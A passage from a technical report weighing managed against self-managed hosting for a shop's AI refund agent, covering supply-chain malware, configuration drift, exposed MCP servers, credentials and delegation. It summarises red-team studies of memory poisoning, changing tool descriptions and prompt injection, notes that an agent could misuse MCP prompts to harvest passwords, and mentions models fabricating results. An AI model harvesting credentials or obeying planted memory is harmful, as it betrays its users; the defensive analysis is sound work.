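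The first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI's staff blocked the releases a little over an hour later. The malware was available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and was downloaded more than 119,000 times in that period. Many of these downloads would have come from automated systems, so the total doesn't equal the number of victims.

From the 119,000 malicious downloads, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were not pinned to a fixed version and so took the newest one. The library normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, and the malicious downloads are about 46% of that.

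The lock file in the well-run setup would have kept the malware out. PyPI says that the list of versions produced by the Python command "pip freeze" has no checksums and does not count as a lock file. It also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. That would have been more than long enough to keep out the malicious LiteLLM release.

However, three days is too long to wait for a fix to a flaw like Langflow's. PyPI suggests exempting security fixes from the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, already do this by default. The shop would then install a new LangGraph feature after three days and the langchain-core fix the same night.

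Moving the agent's code to a managed runtime would not have changed any of this. If the shop had built its container without pinning LiteLLM's version, AgentCore would have run the malware too. The agent's own virtual machine would have protected other customers but not the credentials inside that machine. Keeping the payment key in a separate refund service, as in the well-run setup, would have done more to limit the loss.

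With a platform-defined agent, the provider decides when to accept new versions of the libraries in the agent's loop. A large provider can inspect them more closely than five developers can. But if it made the same mistake as nearly half of LiteLLM's users, the malware could reach many customers at once.

### More flaws than fixes

AI is contributing to a rise in published security flaws (CVEs). *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) cites a mid-year update from FIRST, an international association of security response teams, showing that the number of published flaws was running more than 46% above FIRST's forecast for 2026. FIRST's forecasters attributed this to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

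A language model can search the code of many projects at once, but a maintainer has to confirm each flaw it finds, repair it without breaking anything else and publish a release. Every organisation that uses the software then has to test and deploy that release. Publication can lag far behind discovery. By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which it uses its models to look for flaws in important software, and VulnCheck could match 126 of them to published CVEs.

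The number of urgent updates rises more slowly than the number of flaws, because maintainers can fix many flaws in one release. A team that installed Langflow 1.11.0, for example, fixed a long list of flaws and needed only one round of tests. A team with one developer to spare may still struggle to keep up.

Experts disagree about how much this increases the danger. VulnCheck found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. It also traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, almost the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck calls the danger overhyped so far and expects access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers for now.

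Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives a more worrying account, concluding that AI is measurably speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploitation grew by almost 100% in Google's figures. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, adds that flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely.

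These findings can both be true. A flaw can be severe before anyone attacks it, and VulnCheck warns that evidence of attacks often appears months or years after publication. Fourteen cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion. It is safer for the shop to assume that urgent fixes will arrive more often than they did in 2025, including when nobody is at work.

### How fast providers patch

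None of these figures shows that providers patch faster than their customers. Orca's alerts come from customers' cloud accounts, and the 20 days that Sysdig cites is a median for organisations in general. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, contributed data to Verizon's 2026 report on security breaches and found that organisations were taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use. That strengthens the case for handing patching to a provider, but it does not measure how quickly providers patch.

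A fair test would take one flaw, such as the one in langchain-core, and record when a fix became available and when the last agent stopped running the old code under each arrangement. The last agent matters because a provider could update its service in a day while some customers stayed on a version they had pinned months earlier.

Public counts of flaws can also make self-managed software look worse than it is. When the maintainers of an open framework find a flaw, they have to tell users to update, so the flaw gets a CVE number and scanners look for it. A provider that repairs its own service has no update for customers to install and may never publish a CVE number. Customers would then see a long list of flaws for LangGraph and a short one for the platform, without knowing whether the platform's code was any better.

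Providers have one advantage in timing, because a provider that runs the agent loop can update every customer before announcing a flaw. Maintainers of open software cannot distribute a fix without also showing attackers where the flaw was, and the Langflow attackers used that kind of information in less than a day. The provider's advantage applies only to flaws that it or a cooperative researcher finds first, and only in code that it controls. If the flaw is in an open library inside the provider's loop, the provider learns of it at the same time as everyone else unless the maintainers warn it privately.

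The provider's staff also work on 23 December, which may matter more to a small firm than any difference in skill. But the shop would benefit only for the parts it had handed over, and it would still have to update langchain-core itself if it kept its LangGraph code. In that case, an automatic scanner and a good set of tests would probably get fixes applied sooner than changing host would.

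## Which arrangement keeps configuration under control

An agent with every security fix installed can still refund too much if someone has set its refund limit too high. Neither arrangement prevents this. A managed platform leaves the customer fewer settings to get wrong, but the customer still chooses most of those that determine what the agent can do, and the provider can change some of the others.

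An agent can be unsafe from its first day because nobody changed a risky default or switched on an optional control. It can also start out safe and become unsafe through configuration drift, a growing difference between its approved and actual settings. A review before launch can catch unsafe defaults, but catching drift requires repeated checks.

### What can drift in an agent

All software can drift, but an agent has more parts that affect its behaviour, and several are not code. Datadog warns that changing a model, a prompt or the data an agent retrieves can alter speed, cost and failure rates "without an obvious code change".

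| Part | How it could change in the refund agent | Who could change it besides the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The shop requests a model by a general name, which starts to lead to a newer version | Model provider |
| Prompt | A developer edits the live instructions to deal with one angry customer and never undoes the edit | Platform provider, if the shop uses the platform's default instructions |
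| Tools | Another company's MCP server rewrites the description of a tool | That company |
| Permissions | Temporary access to the whole customer database becomes permanent | Platform provider, if the shop uses access policies that the provider wrote |
| Network access | An engineer opens a port to examine a fault and forgets to close it | Normally nobody |
| Dependencies | A rebuild installs a newer library because nobody pinned the version | Library's maintainers; platform provider for its own agent loop |
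| Stored memory | The agent saves a customer's false claim as a fact | Anyone who can write to the agent |

### A refund limit that only half returns

Suppose the shop enforces its $50 approval limit in two places. The agent reads the limit from a setting in its container. The refund service keeps its own copy in a database and refuses any larger payment that has no recorded approval.

One Friday evening, the page where managers approve refunds stops working, and complaints pile up. An engineer raises both limits to $500 so that the agent can issue refunds without a manager's approval. The page is working again two hours later, and the engineer goes to bed without recording the change.

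On Monday the developers release an unrelated update. The deployment replaces the agent's container and settings, which returns the agent's limit to $50, but the limit in the refund service's database stays at $500. Everything looks normal because the agent again waits for a manager's approval before refunding a $60 kettle. But the refund service will still pay up to $500 to any caller that skips the approval step. A bug in the agent, or a second agent with no limit of its own, could cause a refund ten times as large as the shop intended to allow without approval.

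The same thing could happen on a managed platform such as AgentCore, where the shop could put the limit in a gateway policy, outside the agent's code. During the outage, the engineer might switch the gateway's policies to the mode that logs decisions but blocks nothing. Deploying a new version of the agent would not switch them back.

### Declared settings and automatic comparison

The usual remedy is to declare every desired setting in files kept in version control with the code, so that each change has an author, a date and a reviewer. A deployment program applies the files to the running system, and engineers may change live settings by hand only in emergencies. Another program regularly compares the live settings with the files.

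This program would have caught the Friday change within minutes, because the refund service's limit is 50 in the file and 500 in the database. It could also restore the declared value automatically, but during the outage that would have undone the engineer's fix. A sensible compromise is to let emergency changes expire after a few hours unless a colleague approves them.

The program compares only the settings declared in the files. If the shop had declared its servers and network rules but not the value in the refund service's database, the program would have found no difference. A self-managed agent has more settings to declare, including those of the cluster and the databases, but the shop can read all of them. A managed platform has fewer, and the shop can compare only those that the provider lets it read.

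Behaviour can also change while every setting stays the same. If the file names a model without fixing its version, the file and the live setting will still match after the provider updates the model. To notice the change, the shop has to test what the agent does. It could run the same 200 old complaints through the agent every night and count how many decisions differ from those its managers agreed with. Models vary a little from run to run, so the shop would first have to learn how many differences are normal.

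Tools need a separate check because an MCP server can change a tool's description, which the model relies on, after a customer has approved it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers for such changes by requesting the list of tools, waiting 30 seconds or calling a tool, and requesting the list again. It flagged 47 of 414 servers for problems with their tool definitions, but did not separate definitions that changed from those that were suspicious from the start. The shop can store a checksum of each approved description and refuse any tool whose description no longer matches.

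Stored memory is the hardest part to check, because it is supposed to change. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks after planting false facts or malicious rules in their memory. On average across twelve models, 42% of these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, compared with 9% when the hostile text was in outside material such as a web page or an email. A company that needs long-term memory should record where each entry came from and delete old entries. The refund agent could do without long-term memory, since the facts it needs are in the order record.

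### Servers that strangers can reach

Some agent software is open to the whole internet. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* reports MCP servers in 80% of cloud environments. Of those environments, 5% had at least one server facing the internet, which is about 4% of all environments (0.80 × 0.05). Wiz's newer *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* puts the share at about one in six environments with MCP servers, or roughly 13% of all environments. Wiz does not explain the increase. More companies may be exposing servers, or Wiz may have become better at finding them.

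Some companies deliberately expose MCP servers for anyone to use, and a well-built server can list its tools openly but block anonymous callers from running them. Of the exposed servers in Wiz's research, about 70% gave an anonymous caller their full list of tools, about 42% returned real data and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. One of them returned a named person's retirement balance without requiring a login.

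Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, scanned for these servers with a probe that lists a server's tools without running them. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had only started looking on 24 April, so much of this growth probably came from the scan finding servers that already existed. The most common server name was LangGraph, used by 362 services, so some of these servers probably belong to agents built with the same framework as the shop's.

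For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched two databases of internet-connected devices for MCP servers and sent each candidate the standard MCP greeting. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one false positive. About 41% of the servers offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal system that gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

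Padilla found that 91.8% of tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to let a program act for a logged-in user. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' data also lacked it. Both figures include any servers that required a secret key instead, so they don't measure how many required no credential at all. Padilla counted that in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

Three days after that scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. It could also mean that many of the 193 were short-lived demonstrations, like those Zhou and colleagues sampled.

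Wiz partly blames old software, reporting that nearly all the exposed servers used the original version of the protocol, which had no authentication. Censys found 89% using a March 2025 version that supports authentication. The results may differ because a server can adapt its version to the one the scanner requests. Either way, upgrading is not enough, because the newer version does not require authentication.

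#### Agent software and model servers

Safe defaults do not always prevent exposure. By default, OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run themselves, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Yet Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 instances on the public internet on 31 January by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Their owners must have changed a setting or put a public server in front of the assistant. Some of these pages may require a login, so the count does not show how many assistants anyone could use.

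In other cases the default configuration is insecure. Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, searched public certificate records for hosts with names that suggest AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". It found about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services, and many were fresh installations without authentication. Intruder reported in The Hacker News (2026) that this AI infrastructure was more exposed and misconfigured than any other software it had investigated. Its method finds only servers with obvious names, and their owners may be less careful than most.

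Larger totals mix agent software with model servers. Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 internet addresses running one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Its research covers both Ollama, a program for running models, and tools for building agents. A stranger who reaches an open Ollama server can use the owner's models and computing power, but Ollama is not an agent with a refund tool. The 169% rise in exposed Langflow servers over nine months is more relevant, because Langflow is a tool for building agents.

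These scans don't show whether the customer or a provider operates the exposed software, but managed hosting can itself cause exposure. Developers often put MCP servers on general hosting services such as Vercel and Railway, which, according to Padilla, give each program a public address without requiring a login. Wiz also found managed cloud endpoints that were reachable from the internet by default. A managed agent platform can offer more protection. AgentCore, for example, provides login checks for the agents it runs, so the shop would be less likely to make this mistake there.

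### The same attacks on different frameworks

A team that runs its own agent also has to choose a framework, and several research groups have tested whether some frameworks resist attacks better than others.

Li and colleagues ran eight models on three open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw, using the same tasks and judge. The frameworks' average scores were almost equal, between 50.4 and 52.3 out of 100. Individual models' scores changed by up to 15 points between frameworks, but no framework was best for every model. The choice of model mattered far more, with scores ranging from 37.9 to 83.9 in the main test of twelve models, all on OpenClaw. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the top-scoring model. It may have inflated its own score, but this should have had less effect on the comparison between frameworks.

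An earlier paper, *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025), suggested a larger difference. It tested the same university information system built in AutoGen and in CrewAI, running 13 test prompts with five models on each. The agents refused 52.3% of the prompts on AutoGen and 30.8% on CrewAI. However, the gap may come from how the researchers arranged the agents, since the AutoGen agents passed control to one another while a central agent assigned the work in the CrewAI version. Refusal rates also understate safety, because some models made up a result instead of refusing or carrying out the attack.

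*WebTrap Park* (2026) tested four web-browsing agent frameworks with the same model, GPT-4o, and their safety scores ranged from 61.67% to 77.41%. This spread is wider than that of Li and colleagues' averages, but similar to what they found for individual models.

*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that most weaknesses come from an agent's design and tools, whichever framework it uses. That would fit Li and colleagues' averages, but the paper's experiment cannot establish it because the agents differed in both framework and task. The CrewAI agent worked as a restaurant receptionist, while the AutoGen agent gave stock advice. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) has a similar problem because it tests the agent software of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only with each company's own models. It also tests OpenClaw with one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which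 allows a fairer comparison.

So no framework is a safe default for every model, and a team that changes its framework or model should repeat its own attack tests. None of these experiments tested a managed platform against the same attacks, so they cannot show whether the refund agent would be safer on AgentCore.

### Managed services with controls left off

Customers often leave a provider's controls unused. Orca Security found that 57.1% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock had not configured its guardrails. Orca describes these organisations as running agents without guardrails, but Bedrock also supplies hosted models to agents that run elsewhere and may have their own guardrails. The shop could be counted in the 57.1% if its self-managed agent called a model through Bedrock and filtered messages with its own software. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many organisations have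 no guardrails at all, and Orca gives no comparable figure for self-managed agents.

Orca also reports that 80% of organisations using Amazon SageMaker keep all five of its insecure default settings. SageMaker is a machine-learning service, not an agent platform, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. It also conflicts with Orca's own figures for each setting:

| Default setting in SageMaker | Organisations that keep it |
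|---|---|
| No encryption with a key from AWS's key management service | 78.3% |
| Administrator ("root") access to the machine | 75.8% |
| Direct access to the internet | 74.6% |
| No private network set up by the customer | 70.8% |
| No requirement to use the safer method of fetching cloud credentials | 47.9% |

If the percentages refer to the same organisations, no more than 47.9% can have kept all five defaults, because only that share kept the fifth. The true share could be much lower. The individual figures still support Orca's broader point, since at least 70% of organisations keep each of the first four.

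Defaults in hosted-model services can be risky too. Orca found that 82.8% of organisations using Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, accepted connections from any internet address. A caller still needs a credential, but anyone who steals one can use it from anywhere.

Providers can fix a bad default, though the fix may not reach existing customers. AWS now adds random characters to the default names of SageMaker's storage areas, because attackers could guess the old ones. Orca found that most organisations using SageMaker still had predictable names. SageMaker customers have improved in other respects. The share of customers with root access fell from 98% in Orca's 2024 report to 75.8%, and the share without the safer credential method fell from 77% to 47.9%.

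### Old models and imposed changes

Customers also keep old models when they add new ones. In March 2026, 22% of the organisations in Datadog's data still used GPT-4o and 19% still used Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar to the shares using the newer GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Many organisations tried new models soon after release, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% in its first month.

Replacing a model can be expensive. A company that switches embedding models has to process its whole document collection again, so many put it off. OpenAI released better and cheaper replacements for its embedding model ada-002 in January 2024, but more than two years later Orca still found ada-002 at 29.1% of organisations with AI model deployments.

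An old model is not necessarily drift. If the shop approved GPT-4o and its agent still runs GPT-4o, the approved and actual settings match. It would be drift if the shop had approved a newer model but forgotten to update one agent. Automatic comparison would find that agent, provided the shop had declared which model version the agent should run.

A provider can also force a change on customers whose settings have not drifted. By the time of Datadog's report, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which left it uncertain how long developers could keep using the model. When a provider retires a hosted model, both self-managed and managed agents that use it have to change.

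Platform customers also face changes made by the provider, such as AWS's new default model and instructions in November. These usually come with release notes, whereas the engineer's Friday change left no record. However, customers can reverse their own drift once they find it, but may be unable to reverse a provider's decision. Imposed changes can also help, because retiring an old model is the surest way to make customers stop using it.

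The shop can prepare for both by naming an exact model version, noting any retirement date in its register of agents and testing the replacement on old complaints before that date. With only five developers, it would probably keep better control of its configuration on a managed platform, because it would have fewer settings to declare and compare. An organisation that already compares its settings automatically would gain less from moving to one.

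## Whose identity and permissions an agent uses

A refund limit protects the shop only if the refund service can identify who is requesting a refund. The service checks only a credential, and it gives whoever presents that credential the access that comes with it. Managed platforms make it easier to give each agent its own identity. But many customers of managed services still use fixed keys, and researchers have found default permissions on both Google's and Amazon's platforms that were far too broad.

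### Four credentials for one agent

Security teams call an account, role or key that software uses instead of a person a non-human identity. The refund agent can have one or borrow a person's. To let it look up the order for the broken kettle, a support manager could click "allow" on a login page. The shop's login system would then issue the agent an access token, a piece of signed text that lets it act as that manager. (Access tokens have nothing to do with the tokens by which providers charge for model use.)

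The developers could instead paste a fixed key into the agent's settings. This key is a long random string that works until someone replaces it. They could also have the agent log in through a service account that the warehouse and bookkeeping programs already share. Or they could give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which are proofs of identity that a program receives while running and that expire within minutes or hours.

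| What the agent presents | What a thief gains | How the shop withdraws access | What the order system's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's token | Whatever the token lets that employee reach | Revoke the employee's grant to the agent | The employee |
| A fixed key | Everything the key permits, until someone replaces it | Replace the key in every program that has a copy | The key, which several programs may use |
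| A shared service account | Everything that any of the programs may do | Change the account's password or key, which interrupts all the programs | The account, but not which program used it |
| Its own identity with short-lived credentials | What this agent may do, for minutes or hours | Disable this agent's identity | The agent |

A fixed key is easy to steal because it is only text. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that such a key does not prove who is presenting it, and that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Deleting a key from the code may not help, because Orca Security notes that it stays in the repository's history, where anyone with access to the repository can find it. Mandiant traced suspicious activity in a global healthcare organisation's cloud to a long-lived credential from the system that builds and deploys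 its software.

A shared account can cause damage even if nobody steals it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose developers were short of time and gave it an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Within two weeks, the agent has placed orders beyond its authority, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed a supplier's bank details. Something similar could easily happen at the shop, because the warehouse program's account can probably do many things that a refund agent never needs to do.

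A short expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A 15-minute credential copied from a log at 2:00 is useless by 2:15. But an intruder who is still inside the agent's container can request a new one, just as the agent does, so the shop has to disable the agent's identity and stop the container. Even then, the last credential may work until it expires, because many systems check only its signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

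An agent with its own identity can also have too many permissions. The guidance from the six national cyber agencies recommends a distinct identity for every agent, according to Enterprise Security Tech, but also describes compromised agents that approve payments while the audit log looks normal. The log would correctly identify the refund agent but would not show that the refund was fraudulent.

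### How common fixed keys and borrowed access are

Most organisations do not yet work in the way the last row of the table describes. In a survey in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), agents most commonly logged in with fixed keys, usernames and passwords, or shared service accounts. Only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, and 21% of organisations kept a register of agents that updates in real time.

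In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), another survey by the industry body the Cloud Security Alliance, 65% of organisations reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent that nobody retires keeps its access, so an agent from a forgotten trial may still have a working key to the customer database.

Neither summary gives a sample size, and both sponsors, Strata and Token Security, sell identity products. The 65% covers incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved a stolen or misused credential. Respondents may also overrate their knowledge. In the second survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones within the year. If both percentages refer to the same organisations, at least half were highly confident even though they had discovered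 unknown agents.

Orca's scans of more than 1,200 organisations found that 29.5% of AI adopters had at least one AI key in an insecure place, which is probably about 15% of all organisations in the sample. Since Orca's 2024 report, the share had risen from 20% to 28.4% among users of OpenAI's software and from 13% to 40% among users of Anthropic's. Among Hugging Face users, it had fallen from 35% to 24.9%.

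Orca does not separate keys that strangers could find from plain-text keys on a machine that only staff can reach. Its figures for keys in code repository history are much lower, at 0.3% and 2.5% of users for the two providers it lists. A thief with a stolen model key can also run up the owner's bill, by as much as $46,000 a day in one case Orca cites, and reach any data the provider stores under that key, but can't use it to issue refunds.

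#### Fixed keys on managed services

Microsoft hosts the models in Azure OpenAI, but Orca found that 94.1% of organisations using the service had left key-based login enabled. Orca's summary describes these organisations as relying on keys, but the data don't establish this, since some of their agents may log in with short-lived credentials instead. Even an unused key is a risk, because someone could steal it and log in.

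Orca also found that 91.2% had no managed identity, Microsoft's term for an identity Azure issues so that nobody has to handle a key. This suggests that most of them use keys, but the setting may describe how the model account connects to other services, not how agents log in to it.

Amazon Bedrock also issues keys, and BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, has published advice on replacing them with temporary credentials. A company can therefore move from its own servers to a managed service and still rely on keys. Disabling key-based login would improve its security more than the move itself.

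#### Agents that use an employee's access

Agents that employees build inside business software often use those employees' own access. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports on data that Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and more than half had agents on two or more platforms. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses the token or key of the employee who set it up, or a connection that a whole team shares. Nudge warns that an organisation's logs then show the employee rather than the agent.

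An employee who moves from sales to finance may leave behind an agent that can still read everything the sales team can. The tokens an employee grants to an AI tool also last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, attackers stole tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take Salesforce data from hundreds of companies.

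Nudge looks mainly at agents that employees create on services such as Zapier, ChatGPT and Claude Managed Agents, so its data offers little evidence about containers like the shop's. It shows that agents on a provider's platform can use a person's access, just as self-managed ones can. None of these surveys and scans directly compares managed and self-managed agents.

### Acting for a customer with only some of their rights

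An agent that uses an employee's full token impersonates that employee. With delegation, the agent acts for a named person, but under its own name and with only some of that person's rights.

When the kettle's buyer logs in, the shop's website gives the agent a token that names the customer. The agent sends this token to the shop's login server, together with its own credential, and asks for access to the order system. The server checks both and issues a new, narrower token. In the format that the OAuth standard defines for such exchanges, the main contents could look like this:

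```json
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" },
  "aud": "order-system",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The subject ("sub") is the customer, and the actor ("act") is the agent. Only the order system ("aud") should accept this token, and only for reading orders. The last two lines give the issue and expiry times in seconds. They are 300 seconds apart, so the token lasts five minutes.

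The server should allow only what both the customer and the agent are permitted to do. Suppose customers may view their own orders, change their address and close their account, while the agent may view orders and request refunds. An agent acting for a customer could then view that customer's orders and do nothing else. A prompt injection could still make the agent read the customer's other orders, but not anyone else's. The order system would log both the customer and the agent.

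The agent can't issue the refund on the customer's authority, but it could do so on the manager's. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission for one specific action. The manager's approval could then produce a token for a $60 refund on this order, and the refund service could reject the token for any other amount or order.

#### Where delegation becomes difficult

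If the manager approves the refund the next morning, the customer's five-minute token will have expired. This doesn't matter for the kettle refund, because the agent has already read the order. An agent that had to monitor a customer's mailbox all night would need access that lasts until morning, and the shop would have to protect that credential almost as carefully as a fixed key.

If the refund agent asks a second agent to check the delivery records, the second should receive no more authority than the first had. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to pass the original limits along a chain of agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also raises the problem that an agent may combine records that are harmless separately into an answer its user has no right to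 see. Checking each record would not catch this.

An agent can also ask the user for a password, which would let it impersonate the user instead of acting through delegation. The Model Context Protocol has a feature for requesting missing information from a person during a job. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to collect credentials, and using it for sensitive information goes against the protocol's own advice.

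### Building an agent identity without a platform

A team that manages its own agent has to give it a way to prove its identity before it can get a short-lived credential. If the agent does that with a fixed key stored in its container, the short-lived credential adds little security.

SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities, avoids this starting key. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE, a program that implements it, as one way to identify agents. The shop would run a SPIRE server, plus a small helper program on each machine in its cluster. The developers would then register a rule, such as one that gives the identity "refund-agent" to any container built from the refund agent's image and running under a certain cluster account.

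When the container starts, the agent requests an identity from the helper on the same machine. The helper checks with the operating system and the cluster which program is making the request, so it needs no password. If the program matches the rule, the server signs a certificate in the agent's name, valid for perhaps an hour, and the helper renews it before it expires. An intruder who copies the container's image and runs it on their own machine can't get a certificate, because no helper there will confirm the program's identity.

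The certificate proves who the agent is but doesn't give it any permissions. To get them, the agent presents the certificate to an OAuth login server, which issues access tokens like the one above. An extension called DPoP ties each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. Another standard, SCIM, can create and remove an agent's accounts in several systems at once, which would help when people forget to retire an agent.

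This is a lot of infrastructure for five developers to run. If the SPIRE server were down for longer than the certificates last, the agent could no longer log in anywhere. Teams on rented machines usually have an easier option, since the large cloud companies can issue short-lived credentials to containers in their clusters. AgentCore's identity service also accepts agents that run elsewhere, so a self-managed agent can have a provider-issued identity without moving to the provider's platform.

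Neither arrangement removes every fixed key. Payment services and model providers commonly issue keys, and the shop can't make them accept its certificates. It can only guard each key, as it does the payment key in the well-run setup, and replace it regularly. In a SANS survey that Orca cites, 92% of organisations failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days.

#### What a platform takes over

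A managed platform needs fewer steps because it started the agent's machine and can already identify the agent running on it. AgentCore and Microsoft's Foundry both create an identity when the customer deploys an agent, so the shop would have no SPIRE server or helpers to maintain. For a small team, that reduction in work may determine whether the agent gets its own identity at all.

A platform's identity system can also spread a compromise from one company to another. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a customer can create agents from a "blueprint" that another company publishes. Katie Knowles of Datadog demonstrated that an attacker who compromises the publisher also compromises the blueprint's users (summarised in Art, 2026, *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*). Customers should therefore give these agents no more access than they would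 give the publisher.

### NIST's unfinished work

NIST has not yet issued a step-by-step guide to agent identity. The February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. It also asked the public basic questions, such as how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

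The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of those comments and a resource hub, and NIST is still taking feedback. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.) NIST has also started a series of related posts. *Back to the Future* appeared in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. NIST plans to finish the project with a practice guide containing example systems that it will build from commercial technology.

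The project initially covers agents inside organisations and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. It should therefore help the shop manage its own refund agent, but not help it recognise a customer's personal AI agent that logs in with the customer's password and asks for a refund. NIST considers such consumer cases harder, because a company has little control over the customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person.

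Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agreed that the agency's existing identity guidelines provide a foundation but don't fully cover agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several wanted each agent to have a unique identity and a way to revoke its access at machine speed. One of them, Okta, sells identity services, but firms with less to gain, such as Ericsson, also agreed.

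The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. At its recent meeting in San Francisco, groups discussed OAuth, identities for programs that span several systems, and ways to trace what agents do on someone's behalf. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards bodies have worked on most of these questions for decades, and asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. For example, the token for the kettle order names the customer, so if the shop passed it along a chain of agents, every system that logged it would have a record of who had complained.

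The shop can use OAuth, SPIFFE and narrow, short-lived tokens now, and NIST expects later standards to build on them.

### Who was at fault for excessive permissions

A platform can give an agent its own identity and still attach too many permissions to it. This happened on Google's Vertex AI, where a deployed agent could use a "service agent", an account that Google manages so that its service can reach the customer's resources. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that this account had excessive permissions by default. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, dates the finding to 31 March 2026.

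The researchers deployed a malicious agent in a test environment and obtained the account's credentials. With these they could read all the stored data in the customer's project and download restricted software from Google's own repositories. Altering the software that customers' agents run on would have been much worse, but Google told them that other controls prevent the account from doing so.

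Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses and changed part of the deployment process. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. XM Cyber, which found other ways to take over service agents in Vertex AI, explains that these accounts often receive permissions for a whole project automatically because services can't function without them.

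Most of the fault here was Google's. Customers who followed the normal steps got the excessive permissions without choosing them. They also could not edit the list of Google services that the agent's tokens covered. That list included Gmail and Drive, although the account lacked the further permission needed to open either. An attacker would first have had to get hostile code into the agent, and the customer would share the fault for letting it in. Customers who keep the default account now that Google has documented the risk bear more of the blame, but the default they would need to change was still Google's choice.

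#### AgentCore

BeyondTrust reported in 2026 that anyone with a certain permission, which customers grant in AgentCore, can run commands inside an agent's microVM without going through the model or its guardrails. That person can then obtain the temporary credentials of the agent's role and do whatever the role allows. Isolation between sessions does not prevent this, because the intruder enters with a valid permission.

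AWS provides this function deliberately and recommends withholding permission to use it from anyone who does not need to run commands directly. Container clusters usually have a similar permission, so self-managed agents share the weakness. A customer who grants the permission widely is largely responsible for the result, but AWS makes this mistake easy by including the permission in its ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore. AWS's audit service does not record these commands by default, although the runtime's own log does.

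BeyondTrust mainly recommends denying the permission to everyone except a short list of people, giving each agent's role as few rights as possible and switching on the missing audit records. Customers can also limit who may call an agent by attaching rules to its runtime, as AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes.

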